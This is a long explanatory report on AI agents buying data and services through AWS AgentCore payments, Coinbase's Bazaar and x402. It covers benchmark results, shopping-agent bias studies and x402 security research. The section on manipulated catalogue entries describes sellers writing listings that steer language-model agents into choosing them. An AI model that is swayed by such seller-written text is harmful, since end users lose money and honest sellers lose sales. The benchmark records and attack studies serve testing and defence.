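When an agent doesn't know where to buy something, it can search the Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue of services. The developer first adds the catalogue to AgentCore Gateway as a "target", which by default needs no login, according to AWS's *Coinbase Bazaar via AgentCore Gateway*. The agent then has separate tools for searching the catalogue, calling a service it has found, and validating a seller's endpoint, the web address where the service takes requests.

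Coinbase's *Discover services (Bazaar)* explains that a buyer can search in ordinary words and filter by network and maximum price. Developers could have the research agent look for share prices only from sellers that accept USDC on Base and charge at most five cents. The network filter excludes offers that the wallet can't pay because its money is on another network.

A search returns at most 20 services. Coinbase ranks them by how well they match the query and by a quality score based on:

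- the number of different buyers in the past 30 days
- the number of payments in the same period
- how recently someone used the service
- how complete its description is

Coinbase recalculates the usage figures every six hours and limits how many results can come from one web domain. Each result also shows the service's recent calls and number of payers.

The catalogue has grown since the preview, when AWS advertised over 10,000 endpoints. Coinbase now puts the number at more than 23,000, although AWS's setup instructions still give the old figure. Many entries may get little or no use. The better-known sellers include the search companies Exa and Firecrawl, according to Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic.Market*, which presents a website for browsing the services.

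Sellers don't have to apply to be listed. Coinbase's *x402 Bazaar (Discovery Layer)* says the catalogue adds a service once Coinbase's facilitator has settled a payment for it, if the seller has supplied the required description. Sellers can make that payment themselves, so a listing doesn't prove that anyone else has bought the service. Services that go 30 days without a payment disappear from the results.

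### What "curated" means

In August, AWS wrote that it had updated the Bazaar server to "a curated list of high-quality endpoints". But Coinbase, which runs the server, says searches cover the full catalogue and rank reviewed services above the rest. Coinbase is in a better position to know, so developers should assume that their agents can still find sellers nobody has reviewed.

Coinbase's *Get discovered (Bazaar)* lists what a service needs before Coinbase will consider it for the curated group:

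| Requirement | What the seller must show |
| --- | --- |
| Live payments | The service accepts real money, not only test tokens |
| Availability | It was available at least 99% of the time over 30 days |
| Health | It passes Coinbase's regular automatic checks |
| Description | An agent can learn when to use it, what to send, what it costs and what its errors mean |
| Validation | Coinbase can reach it and receives a correct 402 reply |

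Coinbase then selects services by hand, considering their quality, the range of categories in the catalogue and "ecosystem fit". If a curated service fails several checks in a row, Coinbase lowers its ranking and then removes it from the curated group, but restores it once it recovers.

These requirements help screen out broken services. A service with 99% availability is down for at most 7.2 hours in 30 days. But none of them tests whether a share price is correct or whether two cents is a reasonable price for it. A reviewer may consider accuracy when judging quality, though Coinbase says it can't guarantee that any individual listing is correct. Sellers also write their own descriptions, and dishonest sellers could use them to influence the model.

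Circle has a smaller rival catalogue of more than 600 services. Circle continuously checks that the services are working and screens the sellers' wallets against sanctions lists. These checks don't establish whether the data is accurate either.

### From a list of sellers to a choice

Discovery gives the agent a list of sellers, and the agent then selects one to buy from. The Bazaar's ranking influences the agent's choice. AgentCore payments is not involved until the agent has chosen, when it checks whether the price fits the session's budget.

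A developer can approve a few sellers in advance, which leaves the agent almost no choice to make. This is probably best for an agent that buys the same type of data every day. It works less well for open-ended research, where the agent may need a seller the developer has never heard of.

Popularity is a poor guide to unknown sellers because sellers can fake it. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a seller can create its own buyers and send money between its own wallets, losing only the transaction fees. It proposes a rating based on the sellers a buyer already uses, which would cost more to fake.

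Suppose the research agent has paid seller A $5, and another buyer has paid A $2 and seller B $3. In the simplest version of the method, this connection gives B a rating of $2 for the research agent, the smallest of the three payments. If B were a fraud, its owner could create a fake buyer, have it pay B $1,000, and keep the money. But if the fake buyer had paid A only one cent, B's rating would be one cent. To raise that rating, the owner would have to spend real money at a seller they don't control.

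Ramji and colleagues used x402 payment records to test whether several versions of a seller rating could predict the next new seller a buyer would use. Their best predictor ranked the right seller first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a simple count of each seller's customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the rating cost 20% of those buyers' total spending.

The method still measures what buyers chose, not whether they received good data. It also can't help a new agent that hasn't paid anyone yet. The research comes from Circle, which runs a competing catalogue, but its criticism of usage rankings would apply to any catalogue that relied on them.

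### The Agent Money Benchmark

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of how well models handle these purchases. They gave 12 models the same 80 payment tasks and 76 research questions, 1,872 runs in total. The agents paid in real USDC on Solana through x402. In the payment tasks, the agents bought from simulated sellers that shared one receiving wallet. For the research questions, they used live data from outside sources.

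All three authors work at BlockRun, including its founder and chief executive, Vicky Fu, whom AWS quoted praising AgentCore payments in its August post. BlockRun ran the models through its own gateway. It also sells access to models, so it benefits if developers decide to choose carefully between them. This is a reason to want an independent repetition, although the results do little to encourage letting agents spend money.

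#### Payment tasks

Each payment task came with a budget. The agent had to buy the data it needed, calculate an answer and submit an expense report. In an easy task, it had to find the combined market value of two companies. All 12 models bought the same two share prices and two company filings for three cents and got the right answer.

In 26 of the 80 tasks, the main difficulty was a dishonest seller. The seller might quote more than its listed price, request payment again for data the agent had already bought, or deliver the wrong item. Agents could check their purchase history and compare a quote with the listed price, but they had to choose to. Ordinary code then compared the blockchain payments with the quotes, deliveries and expense reports.

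The models failed 175 of the 960 payment runs, and 119 of the failures involved a payment or budget error. They passed 94% of the runs that mainly tested budgeting but only 66% of those with dishonest sellers. Chen and colleagues assigned one main cause to each failure:

| Main cause of failure | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Paid twice for the same thing | 55 |
| Paid more than the listed price | 55 |
| Wrong final answer | 25 |
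| Wrong or untraceable data, or a failed delivery reported as received | 12 |
| Accepted an expired quote or an unapproved seller | 10 |
| Incorrect expense report | 10 |
| Did not finish | 8 |

When sellers requested a repeat payment, agents paid 52 of 108 times. Agents were better at spotting inflated prices, accepting 60 of 343.

Results varied widely between models. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. GPT-6 Luna passed 36 and correctly handled only two of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers. Models from the same company also behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

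| Model | Payment tasks passed (of 80) | Tasks with a payment or budget error | Average cost per payment task | Average research score (of 100) | Estimated waste per $100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 0 | $1.43 | 73.6 | $21.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 0 | $0.26 | 68.4 | $24.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 0 | $0.76 | 65.2 | $26.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 0 | $1.15 | 68.8 | $32.9 |
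| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 0 | $0.28 | 52.3 | $33.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 4 | $1.97 | 62.9 | $37.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 12 | $0.44 | 54.3 | $58.4 |
| Beam 1.0 | 61 | 10 | $0.13 | 41.8 | $58.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 60 | 19 | $0.31 | 50.4 | $58.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 28 | $0.28 | 49.3 | $65.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56 | 20 | $0.31 | 43.5 | $66.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 26 | $0.07 | 42.4 | $70.8 |

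The costs include both running the model and buying data. A careful buyer can be inexpensive. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, passed 78 tasks at less than a fifth of Claude Fable 5.2's cost.

#### Research questions

The research questions covered subjects such as share prices, cryptocurrency and prediction markets, where people bet on events. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the 12 models in the test, scored each answer against a list of criteria, and the researchers then reviewed every score by hand. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished in the lower half, so any bias towards its own answers can't have been large.

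The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed only 43 of the 76 questions. The agents often bought suitable data but used it badly. On one question, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each paid $0.0075 for the same hourly price data. GLM scored 87 out of 100, while Luna scored zero because the prices it reported failed a required check.

In another case, the user said that the odds of a US interest-rate cut had jumped on the prediction market Polymarket and asked why. GPT-6 Astra paid $0.012 for a web search and the contents of one page, found that the movement was actually in the odds of a rate rise, and scored 72. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent almost twice as much, $0.0225, on three sets of market data. It never checked that the market it used was for the right meeting, and scored zero.

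With Claude Fable 5.2, data cost an average of 0.7 cents per question and running the model cost $2.20. With GPT-6 Luna, data cost 1.1 cents and running the model cost 1.5 cents. A developer using an expensive model could save more by shortening its reasoning than by finding cheaper data.

#### How the benchmark measures waste

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of each $100 a model would waste. If a payment task fails, everything spent on it counts as waste, including the cost of running the model. A research answer counts as waste in proportion to the points it missed, so if an answer costs $1 and scores 80 out of 100, 20 cents is waste.

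For each type of task, they divide the total waste by the total cost. They then assume that the user spends half the money on each type:

Waste per $100 = 50 × (share wasted on payment tasks) + 50 × (share wasted on research)

Claude Fable 5.2 wasted 2.7% on payment tasks and 39.2% on research, or about $21 in total (50 × 0.027 + 50 × 0.392). More than $19 of this is the cost of running the model on research questions where it missed points. Sellers took very little of it, so "waste" here mainly measures answer quality.

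The half-and-half split affects the ranking. When Chen and colleagues used what each model actually spent, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 20.2% waste and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 24.4%, even though Fable wasted a smaller share on both types of task. Fable spent more of its money on research, where both models wasted the most.

Research waste also gives more weight to expensive questions. GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the available points on average, but its research waste was 65.5% because its worst answers tended to cost the most.

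The payment tasks involved tiny sums, so the measure can exaggerate the harm from an error. A duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent makes the entire run count as waste, and an average payment run for Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost 44 cents, 440 times as much. The test doesn't measure whether the same models would be more careful with a larger purchase, such as a $150 hotel room.

Each model also attempted each task only once, and a model may behave differently on a second attempt. The published uncertainty ranges account for the choice of tasks but not for this variation. Even without it, the ranges for the top three models overlap so much that their order is uncertain: $12.5–29.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, $9.4–35.9 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $19.3–32.8 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between these models and GPT-6 Luna, at $63.8–77.4, is much too large to be explained by the choice of tasks.

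### Which errors a session limit would stop

AWS acknowledges in its August post that an agent may "repeat a payment because of an unexpected retry", and offers the session's spending limit as protection. The benchmark didn't use AgentCore payments, but such a limit would have helped little in one of its published tasks.

The agent had a budget of $0.024 and had made 12 purchases at $0.001 each when one seller requested payment again for a company filing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the extra $0.001 and finished with a total of $0.013. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the filing from another seller for $0.010 and finished at $0.022. A session limit equal to the $0.024 budget would have allowed both. A limit of $0.012 would have stopped the duplicate payment, but it would also have stopped Opus from buying the filing elsewhere.

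The benchmark's grading also looks strict in this example, because Sonnet failed and Opus passed even though Sonnet spent 0.9 cents less on data. A business might reasonably pay the small extra charge to get on with the work, but an agent that pays every repeat charge, as Sonnet did, is easy to exploit because a dishonest seller can keep asking for more money.

None of the seven main causes of failure was exceeding the budget. A session limit would therefore have prevented few of the 175 failures, if any, though it would have capped the loss in each. The errors need different checks:

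| Error | Would a session limit stop it? | Check that would |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate payment | Only if the total went over the limit | Look for an earlier receipt for the same item |
| Price above the listed one | Only if the total went over the limit | Compare the quote with the listed price |
| Expired quote or unapproved seller | No | Check the expiry time and a list of approved sellers |
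| Wrong data | No | Compare the delivery with the request |
| Incorrect expense report | No | Write the report from the payment records |
| Wrong answer | No | Review the agent's work |

Ordinary code can compare receipts and prices before it calls ProcessPayment, without relying on the model to do so. Duplicate payments and inflated prices were the main cause of 110 failures. If these checks had caught all of them and nothing else had gone wrong in those runs, the failure rate would have fallen from 18% to about 7%.

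Real purchases are harder to check than those in the benchmark. An agent may have a good reason to buy the same share price again ten minutes later, so a rule against duplicates needs a time limit that suits the data. A seller's price in the catalogue may be out of date, and sites that use AWS WAF can charge different agents different prices. A developer can have the software pause when a quote is, say, 20% above the expected price, but someone then has to decide what the agent should do.

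### Experiments with shopping agents

Researchers independent of BlockRun have studied a different problem, that an agent can choose badly even when every seller is honest. Their experiments tested how agents choose between ordinary products in online shops.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) varied the prices, ratings and persuasive messages shown to AI agents, and found that the agents reacted much more strongly than people did. OpenAI's o4 Mini favoured the higher-rated product by 81 percentage points, so it chose almost entirely by rating. When the ratings were equal, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 93 points. Choosing the cheaper of two equally rated products is sensible, but if an agent relies this heavily on one number, anyone who can change that number can influence what it buys.

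An agent's choice also depends on where a product appears on the page. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found large position effects that differed between models. After an update, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row instead of the bottom row. Telling an agent to pay attention to price made it more sensitive to price, but significant position effects remained. Buyers may therefore pay more or get a lower-rated product because of where the seller's offer appeared.

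*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) offers a way to express such effects in money. Suppose one of two similar products has a "best seller" label. The researcher raises the price of the labelled product until the agent chooses each one half the time. If the labelled product then costs $3 more than the other, the label is worth $3 to the agent. Developers could use the same method to measure how much extra their agent would pay for data because its seller is listed first.

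Most of the models in the two 2025 experiments are now old, and current ones may have weaker biases. The reversal in Gemini is still a warning that a model update could change which sellers an agent chooses, even if nobody changes its code. The differences between Claude models in BlockRun's test also suggest that developers should repeat their purchasing tests whenever they change models.

The Bazaar ranks its search results and shows how many buyers each service has had. If agents treat those counts like product ratings, sellers have a strong incentive to inflate them. A developer can shuffle the results before the model reads them, which removes any consistent advantage from being first but also discards the useful information in Coinbase's ranking. For simple data such as share prices, ordinary code that picks the cheapest offer from a short list of approved sellers may work better.

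## Settlement and delivery: when payment and service come apart

An agent can find a good seller, accept a fair price and still not get what it paid for. Ideally, settled payments and deliveries match one to one. If the research agent buys share prices for two cents, the seller should receive two cents and the agent one set of prices. With x402, the agent may get the prices without the seller receiving the money, or the seller may receive the money and still refuse the request.

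This happens because the web and the blockchain work at different speeds. A server can answer in milliseconds and can't take back data it has sent. Base adds a new block of transactions about every two seconds, and a blockchain occasionally replaces its latest blocks, which can remove a payment that seemed complete. The facilitator, which connects the two, checks the payment proof first and submits the payment to the blockchain only later.

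Card payments also have separate approval and collection steps, but the card issuer puts a hold on the money when it approves a purchase. An x402 check doesn't. Before settlement, the wallet's owner can spend the money elsewhere, the authorisation can expire, or another copy of the same proof can settle first.

### Three studies of the gap

Three groups of researchers published security studies of x402 in 2026. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, turned the ideal into four conditions:

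- The seller delivers only if the payment becomes final.
- The number of deliveries equals the number of settlements.
- Nobody can use the same payment proof twice.
- The facilitator reports a payment as final only after an agreed number of blocks.

They then ran more than 25,000 payment requests in 48 configurations, mostly on a single computer, and tested four live services that accept test tokens.

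In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) added that a payment should buy one particular item, and that a seller should start costly work only once the money is secure. They tested Coinbase's SDKs (toolkits) for sellers, its live facilitator, and an AI service built on thirdweb's software. For each fault, they asked whether the protocol, the SDK or the seller's set-up was responsible.

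*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 facilitators, which handled 99% of the x402 transactions observed in the study, against eight security rules. Every facilitator broke at least one rule, and there were 49 violations in total.

### Failures that cost the seller

#### Delivery before settlement

A seller that delivers as soon as the facilitator has checked the proof goes unpaid if settlement then fails. Li and colleagues measured this in up to 5.18% of requests with honest facilitators. That figure is almost no guide to real networks, because they had set the probability that the blockchain would drop a payment at 5%. With 5,000 requests per test, random variation alone would produce results between about 4.4% and 5.6%. They saw no dropped payments on the public test network, and they present their figures as controlled estimates.

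Real settlements usually fail for more ordinary reasons. Wang and colleagues found that 1.99% of x402 settlement transactions on Base failed between October and December 2025, compared with 0.018% on Solana. In 56% of the Base failures, someone had already used or cancelled the authorisation; in 39%, the wallet didn't have enough money; and in 5%, the authorisation had expired. The blockchain records don't show whether these were attacks or harmless retries, or whether the seller had already delivered.

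Ling and colleagues found a failure rate of only about 0.02% in their own settlement records from Base. The two samples cover different sets of transactions, so neither rate is necessarily typical.

Wang and colleagues found that an early version of Coinbase's SDK for Flask, a Python toolkit for websites, released the paid content too early, right after the check. Ling and colleagues found a narrower fault in the Flask software, which didn't collect payment when the server redirected the buyer to another address. The other eight Coinbase adapters they examined handled redirects correctly.

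#### One payment, several deliveries

The blockchain accepts each authorisation only once, but it doesn't track how many times the seller's server delivers. If several copies of a proof arrive together, they may all pass the check before any of them settles.

In the worst case Li and colleagues recorded, a live service answered 248 of 1,000 simultaneous requests that carried the same payment, collecting $0.001 for service priced at $0.248. The result was much milder when Ling and colleagues tested Coinbase's facilitator with real money. They sent 20 copies of a paid request at a time, and the seller delivered twice in three of 50 rounds and never more than twice. Both tests exposed the same weakness, but the loss depends heavily on the seller's software and on how many requests arrive at once.

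#### The wrong item

The wallet's signature doesn't cover the item, so Ling and colleagues could use a payment for one item to obtain another at the same price. This worked in all 100 attempts. None of the four official Coinbase SDKs they audited properly checked for this.

The seller still receives the right amount, so the harm is indirect. For example, a buyer might get something the seller had marked as sold out or meant to offer only to certain customers. In June 2026, 331 of the 868 hosts in Coinbase's catalogue offered several items at the same price. These sellers might be vulnerable, but the count doesn't show how many have suffered losses.

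#### Copies in a cache

Many websites use a cache, which stores copies of pages to answer later requests faster. A cache can send a paid page to people who haven't paid unless the seller's server marks the page as private. In a test by Li and colleagues, an nginx web server with caching switched on sent a paid page to all 1,000 visitors who hadn't paid. When the seller's server added an instruction not to store the page, none of the 1,000 received it. One of the live services had the same fault.

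#### Prices that depend on use

Billing by use gives buyers further ways to avoid paying. Ling and colleagues tested an AI service that used thirdweb's version of the "upto" scheme. The buyer had authorised one cent in total, and 50 requests arrived at once. Each passed the check because the whole cent was still available. The service produced answers worth 4.7 cents but collected about a tenth of a cent, leaving 98% unpaid.

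In another test, the facilitator accepted only ten settlements per second but checked proofs much faster. The service answered all 50 requests but collected payment for five.

In the thirdweb version, one signature created an allowance that could be used repeatedly. The Permit2 version described earlier prevents this, but several signatures can still draw on the same balance.

Even perfect settlement wouldn't solve the pricing problem for models that write hidden reasoning before they answer. Suppose two requests produce the same visible answer, but the seller spends one cent on the first and 16 cents on the second. A seller that bases its price only on the visible text must charge the same for both. Ling and colleagues prove that no such price can be fair to both sides:

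(price ÷ lowest cost) × (highest cost ÷ price) = highest cost ÷ lowest cost

The price cancels out when the two ratios are multiplied, so lowering one raises the other. Here their product is always 16, and the best compromise is to make both ratios 4, its square root. At a price of four cents, the buyer of the cheap answer pays four times its cost, and the seller recovers only a quarter of the cost of the expensive one.

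Ling and colleagues estimate that a hostile buyer could raise a seller's costs to between 35 and 3,213 times the price, depending on the model. The estimates rely on published figures for hidden reasoning, which the researchers couldn't measure. A seller can avoid the dilemma by charging for the hidden text, but the buyer can't check how much of it the model produced.

### Failures that cost the end user

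An end user can also pay and receive nothing. With the usual USDC payment on Base, anyone who obtains a copy of the payment proof can submit it to the blockchain. Li and colleagues tested this on a live service by submitting the proof before the service's facilitator did. The money went from buyer to seller, but the facilitator's attempt failed because the authorisation had already been used. The server therefore returned HTTP 402 instead of the data.

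The attacker can't redirect the money and has to pay a blockchain fee of about a cent, so the attack makes sense only as sabotage. It also requires access to the decrypted request, which a compromised proxy or logging system might have.

Kim and colleagues' token standard includes a second type of transfer that only the recipient can submit. Using it would prevent outsiders from submitting the payment, but it would also prevent a facilitator from submitting it directly for the seller.

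The same loss can happen without an attacker. A facilitator may stop waiting and report a failure while the transaction is still pending. If the transaction then succeeds, the seller has the money, but its software treats the payment as failed and refuses to deliver. An agent that interprets the refusal as a new request for payment may pay again.

### Manipulated catalogue entries

An agent can also lose money when a seller tricks it into choosing and paying for that seller's service. Li and colleagues tested a simulated search with one added listing whose name and description were written to appeal to language models. MiniMax-M2.7 chose it in 71.8% of cases, GPT-5.3 in 69.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 68.8%.

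They also tested fake sellers with realistic descriptions. One fake seller per category received 27.5% of choices on average, and five received 60.2%. With five fake sellers, the share was 93.3% for document services, but competition from many honest sellers kept it to no more than 20% for cryptocurrency data.

The search used listings from x402scout, another catalogue, and ranked them mainly by how well their text matched the query. Coinbase's Bazaar also ranks by past use, so a new fake seller would probably rank lower there. Bazaar's limit on results from one domain would help less, because each fake seller in the experiment had its own domain. The three models are also well behind current ones.

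The experiment measured which seller the agents chose, not how much money they lost. If the chosen seller delivers bad data, the end user loses the money they paid and honest sellers lose a sale.

### Losses for facilitators

Facilitators pay the blockchain fee even when settlement fails. Wang and colleagues estimate that facilitators have spent about $202,000 on fees for x402 payments, including $5,800 on failed ones. The loss is small so far, but an attacker can increase it by submitting payments that are bound to fail or unusually expensive to process.

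From the 49 rule violations, Wang and colleagues derived 31 vulnerabilities: 15 that could disrupt service, 12 that could let buyers avoid paying, three that could run up a facilitator's fees and one that could let an attacker take a facilitator's own assets. For ethical reasons, they didn't carry out the service disruptions, and they demonstrated only two of the 12 payment vulnerabilities from start to finish, so their claim that all 31 are exploitable is too strong. They confirmed the theft risk by having one of the busiest facilitators submit a harmless token approval.

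A fault at a large facilitator can affect many sellers at once. About 93% of the sellers in one dataset used only one facilitator, and Ling and colleagues found that one operator settled payments for 74% of the active sellers they studied on Base.

### What AgentCore payments can prevent

None of the three studies tested AgentCore payments. Their results still matter to its users, because many sellers rely on the Coinbase software that the researchers did test. AgentCore payments works for the buyer, so it has little control over most of these failures:

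| Failure | Who loses | Who can prevent it | What AgentCore payments can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery before settlement | Seller | Seller | Nothing |
| One payment, several deliveries | Seller | Seller or facilitator | Nothing |
| Payment used for another item | Seller | Protocol designers | Nothing |
| Paid page in a cache | Seller | Seller | Nothing |
| Unpaid model output | Seller | Seller and facilitator | Nothing |
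| Outsider submits the payment | End user | Protocol designers | Cap the total loss |
| Facilitator wrongly reports a failure | End user | Facilitator and seller | Cap the total loss |
| Manipulated catalogue entry | End user and honest sellers | Catalogue operator and developer | Restrict tools through Gateway and cap the loss |

AgentCore payments returns the payment proof to the buyer's software, so it can't stop a dishonest buyer from reusing the proof. Such a buyer also doesn't need to use AWS. AWS has more influence as a supplier to sellers. Its web application firewall, AWS WAF, delivers a page only after the payment settles, which avoids the simplest kind of unpaid delivery.

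The session limit caps an honest end user's loss, but if the research agent keeps paying two cents for prices it never receives, it can waste the full one-dollar limit in 50 attempts.

AWS's payment status doesn't cover settlement, so developers should have their software check the blockchain for the transfer before it pays again. If the transfer isn't there, it is safest to wait until the first authorisation expires, since the seller might still collect the payment. AWS's sample terms set a five-minute limit, which could be a long wait for a share price. For a two-cent purchase, it may be better to accept the possible loss and try another seller.

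### The proposed repairs and their cost

#### Waiting for settlement

The most direct repair is for sellers to deliver only after the payment has settled. Li and colleagues prove that this works if the facilitator is honest and the blockchain rarely drops older blocks. They assume that the risk falls exponentially with the number of blocks, *k*:

risk ≤ e^(−α*k*)

Here α is a constant that depends on the blockchain. For Base, they recommend waiting for three blocks on purchases under $1 and 12 blocks on purchases over $10. In their tests, the typical delay was 6.0 seconds with three blocks and 25.1 seconds with 12.

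Their formula doesn't justify the longer wait. They aim for a risk below 1% on small purchases and below 0.01% on large ones. If three blocks bring the risk down to 1%, six blocks already bring it down to 1% of 1%, or 0.01%.

Even three blocks may be excessive for very cheap data, since an agent that makes 12 purchases one after another would spend 72 seconds waiting. A 1% risk of losing a two-cent payment costs the seller 0.02 cents on average, so many sellers could reasonably deliver after one block. They would have more reason to wait before confirming a hotel room.

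#### Single-use payment identifiers

A seller can stop duplicate deliveries by recording each payment's identifier before delivering and refusing later requests that reuse it. The seller has to check and record the identifier in a single step, as with AWS's session budget, or two copies of a request could both pass the check. A seller with several servers also needs a record shared by all of them.

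This takes little time. Ling and colleagues built a version that also limited how much each payment could buy, and it added 12 milliseconds per request. Treating honest buyers well is harder. If an agent loses its connection and repeats a request it has already paid for, the seller should send the same answer again instead of refusing.

#### Binding the payment to the item

Ling and colleagues propose that the wallet also sign a short code computed from the full request, so that a payment for one item would fail for any other. Li and colleagues propose that the wallet also sign the facilitator's identity, so that outsiders could not submit the payment.

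Computing the code takes almost no time, but changing the signed message is difficult because the USDC contract accepts only the fields in the existing standard. x402 would need an additional contract or a second signature. At Coinbase's list price, a second signature would cost the developer another half cent, a quarter of the price of the share data. MPP already lets sellers tie a payment to the content of a request.

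#### Cache rules

Sellers can prevent cache leaks by adding one line to the server's reply that forbids shared caching. None of the three SDKs that Li and colleagues audited added this line automatically. The buyer pays nothing extra, but the seller loses the speed of a shared cache and has to produce or fetch the page for each customer.

#### Collecting payment during a long answer

Ling and colleagues suggest collecting payment for model output every 1,000 tokens and stopping the output if a payment fails. This limited the loss to a tenth of a cent per interrupted answer. This method and their other defences together stopped all 500 simulated attacks, so the true success rate for attacks of this kind is probably below 0.6%.

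In the reported tests, the full set of defences added only 28 milliseconds to a typical request. That can't include waiting for the blockchain, because settlement took a median of 1.1 seconds in the same tests. A typical answer had two payment points, so a seller that waited for settlement at each one would add about 2.2 seconds. A seller that didn't wait would save this time but might continue writing the answer after a payment had failed.

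### What has changed since the researchers reported the faults

Ling and colleagues reported their findings to Coinbase in November 2025 and to thirdweb in January 2026. On March 6, the x402 project added a record of Solana payments from the previous two minutes, which helps facilitators recognise duplicates. Ling and colleagues call this a partial fix and recommend a similar one for Base and other Ethereum-type networks.

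Facilitators also have to install SDK updates. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Coinbase/X402/Go package* (2026) warns that sellers paid on Solana are at risk if their facilitator runs an outdated version. The flaw doesn't endanger users' private keys or funds.

Wang and colleagues contacted 14 of the 15 facilitators in January 2026. By February 6, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had confirmed six vulnerabilities between them and fixed some. Coinbase's bug-bounty programme also confirmed a fault that Dria reported. Forged payments from wallets not yet active on the blockchain passed the facilitator's check, so a seller could deliver before settlement failed.

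Li and colleagues sent Coinbase three reports, on outsiders submitting payments, catalogue registration and the missing link between payment and item. Their paper doesn't record a response. Cantina's security review, *Coinbase x402*, found that outsiders could interfere with "upto" payments, and lists this fault as fixed. The fix matches what Li and colleagues saw in the "upto" contract, which accepts a payment only if the facilitator the buyer named submits it. The contract for fixed-price payments still accepted payments submitted by anyone when they tested it.

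x402 now has an optional payment identifier for recognising repeated requests. Sellers can also sign their offers and receipts, which gives a buyer evidence in a dispute. A signed receipt doesn't prove that the data was correct. According to insumermodel, a company blog, x402 developers have an open proposal for separate proof of delivery.

The x402 Foundation gives companies a place to agree on common rules. Four Pillars reports that Wang and colleagues have published a version of their testing tool without the sensitive attack code, and are discussing with Coinbase and others how to build the tool's checks into software development.

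Much of the protection is still voluntary. x402's *Extensions Overview* describes extensions as optional additions that leave the core payment process unchanged, so an agent can attach a unique identifier to its payment and still pay twice if the seller's software ignores the identifier.

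## Consent, liability and refunds

If an end user's agent pays twice, who has to return the money depends partly on whether the agent paid by card or in USDC. It also depends on what the end user agreed to, since authorising a payment usually weakens a claim to a refund.

### A standing budget or approval of each purchase

An end user can either give an agent a budget to spend without further approval, such as the one dollar for the research job, or approve each purchase after seeing the item, the seller and the total.

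AgentCore payments began with standing budgets. In the post on HKU SPACE, Smith and Bachar say end users keep control because they decide when to delegate, top up the wallet and withdraw money. None of these decisions is about a particular purchase.

That is the right design for a one-cent API call. If a check takes ten seconds and the end user's time is worth $30 an hour, approving 100 one-cent calls would take about 17 minutes and cost $8.33 in time, to protect one dollar. A $400 flight is worth checking, because two minutes spent on the date and the passenger's name cost one dollar in time, and a mistake could waste the whole fare.

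As a rough rule, approval is worthwhile when:

chance that the check catches a mistake × loss avoided > cost of checking

If the ten-second check has a 1% chance of catching a mistake, it is worth the time on purchases above about $8. This threshold depends on how reliable the agent is.

Price can also be a poor guide to which purchases need approval. A $5 trial month that renews at $40 needs approval despite the small first payment, because it would cost the end user $445 over a year if nobody cancels. An office that buys the same $45 printer toner every month gains little from approving each order, and could instead give a standing permission that names the product and a maximum price. A one-cent search can do harm unrelated to its price, for example if the agent sends a confidential client's name to an unknown seller.

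#### A hotel booked from a stablecoin wallet

A guest asks an agent to book a $150 room in Lisbon for two nights in June and pay in USDC. A payment session with a $150 limit would allow this booking, but it would also allow a $150 room in July or one the guest can't cancel. The developer should therefore have the agent pause and show the guest the hotel, dates and cancellation terms.

This gives the guest a real choice but leaves weak evidence of it. If the hotel books July, the blockchain shows only that the guest's wallet paid the hotel $150, so the guest has to rely on the developer's records to prove what they approved. If a tax raises the total to $163, the developer has to ask again unless the guest agreed to a margin beforehand.

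Even an approved payment can't be reversed, so if the guest cancels a refundable room, the hotel has to send the money back in a new transfer. Guests can pay for hotels with stablecoins, but a careful developer has to build much of what an ordinary checkout already includes.

### The November checkout

AWS added such a checkout on November 29, 2026, as announced in *AgentCore payments introduces agentic commerce capabilities, with Stripe, PayPal and Amazon Pay*. The agent can find products and prepare an order, but the end user signs an approval of the exact items and total. End users enter their card details in the payment provider's form, so the agent doesn't handle the card number. If something goes wrong, the merchant's existing dispute process applies.

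| | Payment session | November checkout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the end user agrees to | A maximum sum and a period | Particular items and their total |
| When they agree | Before the agent chooses | After the agent has chosen |
| How the money moves | Stablecoins from a wallet | Stripe, PayPal or Amazon Pay |
| If a $45 order rises to $49 | The agent can pay if the budget allows it | The end user has to approve the new total |
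| If the item never arrives | The end user asks the seller for a refund | The merchant's usual dispute process applies |

A signed approval largely provides the proof of the buyer's intent that AWS said in May it still needed, at least for the price and the items. It is less useful for conditions the buyer doesn't see. If an agent describes a room as "two nights in Lisbon, $150" without saying it is non-refundable, the buyer may approve the correct item and total and still be misled.

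Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service*, the buyer is responsible for purchases made with Stripe's consumer services, and the seller, not Stripe, is responsible for the goods.

### Other ways to record approval

Several companies had already designed ways to show that a person authorised an agent's purchase. These methods differ in what the person signs and who can check it later.

Google's AP2 uses signed digital records called mandates. In the version Google published in September 2025, a Cart Mandate recorded the buyer's approval of exact goods and a price, while an Intent Mandate let the agent buy later, without the buyer present, within conditions such as a maximum price. The current documentation describes two main types of mandate, each with two stages. One of these, the Checkout Mandate, covers the items and purchase details that the agent and the merchant have agreed on. AP2 started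 with credit and debit cards, and its developers plan to add bank transfers and digital currencies.

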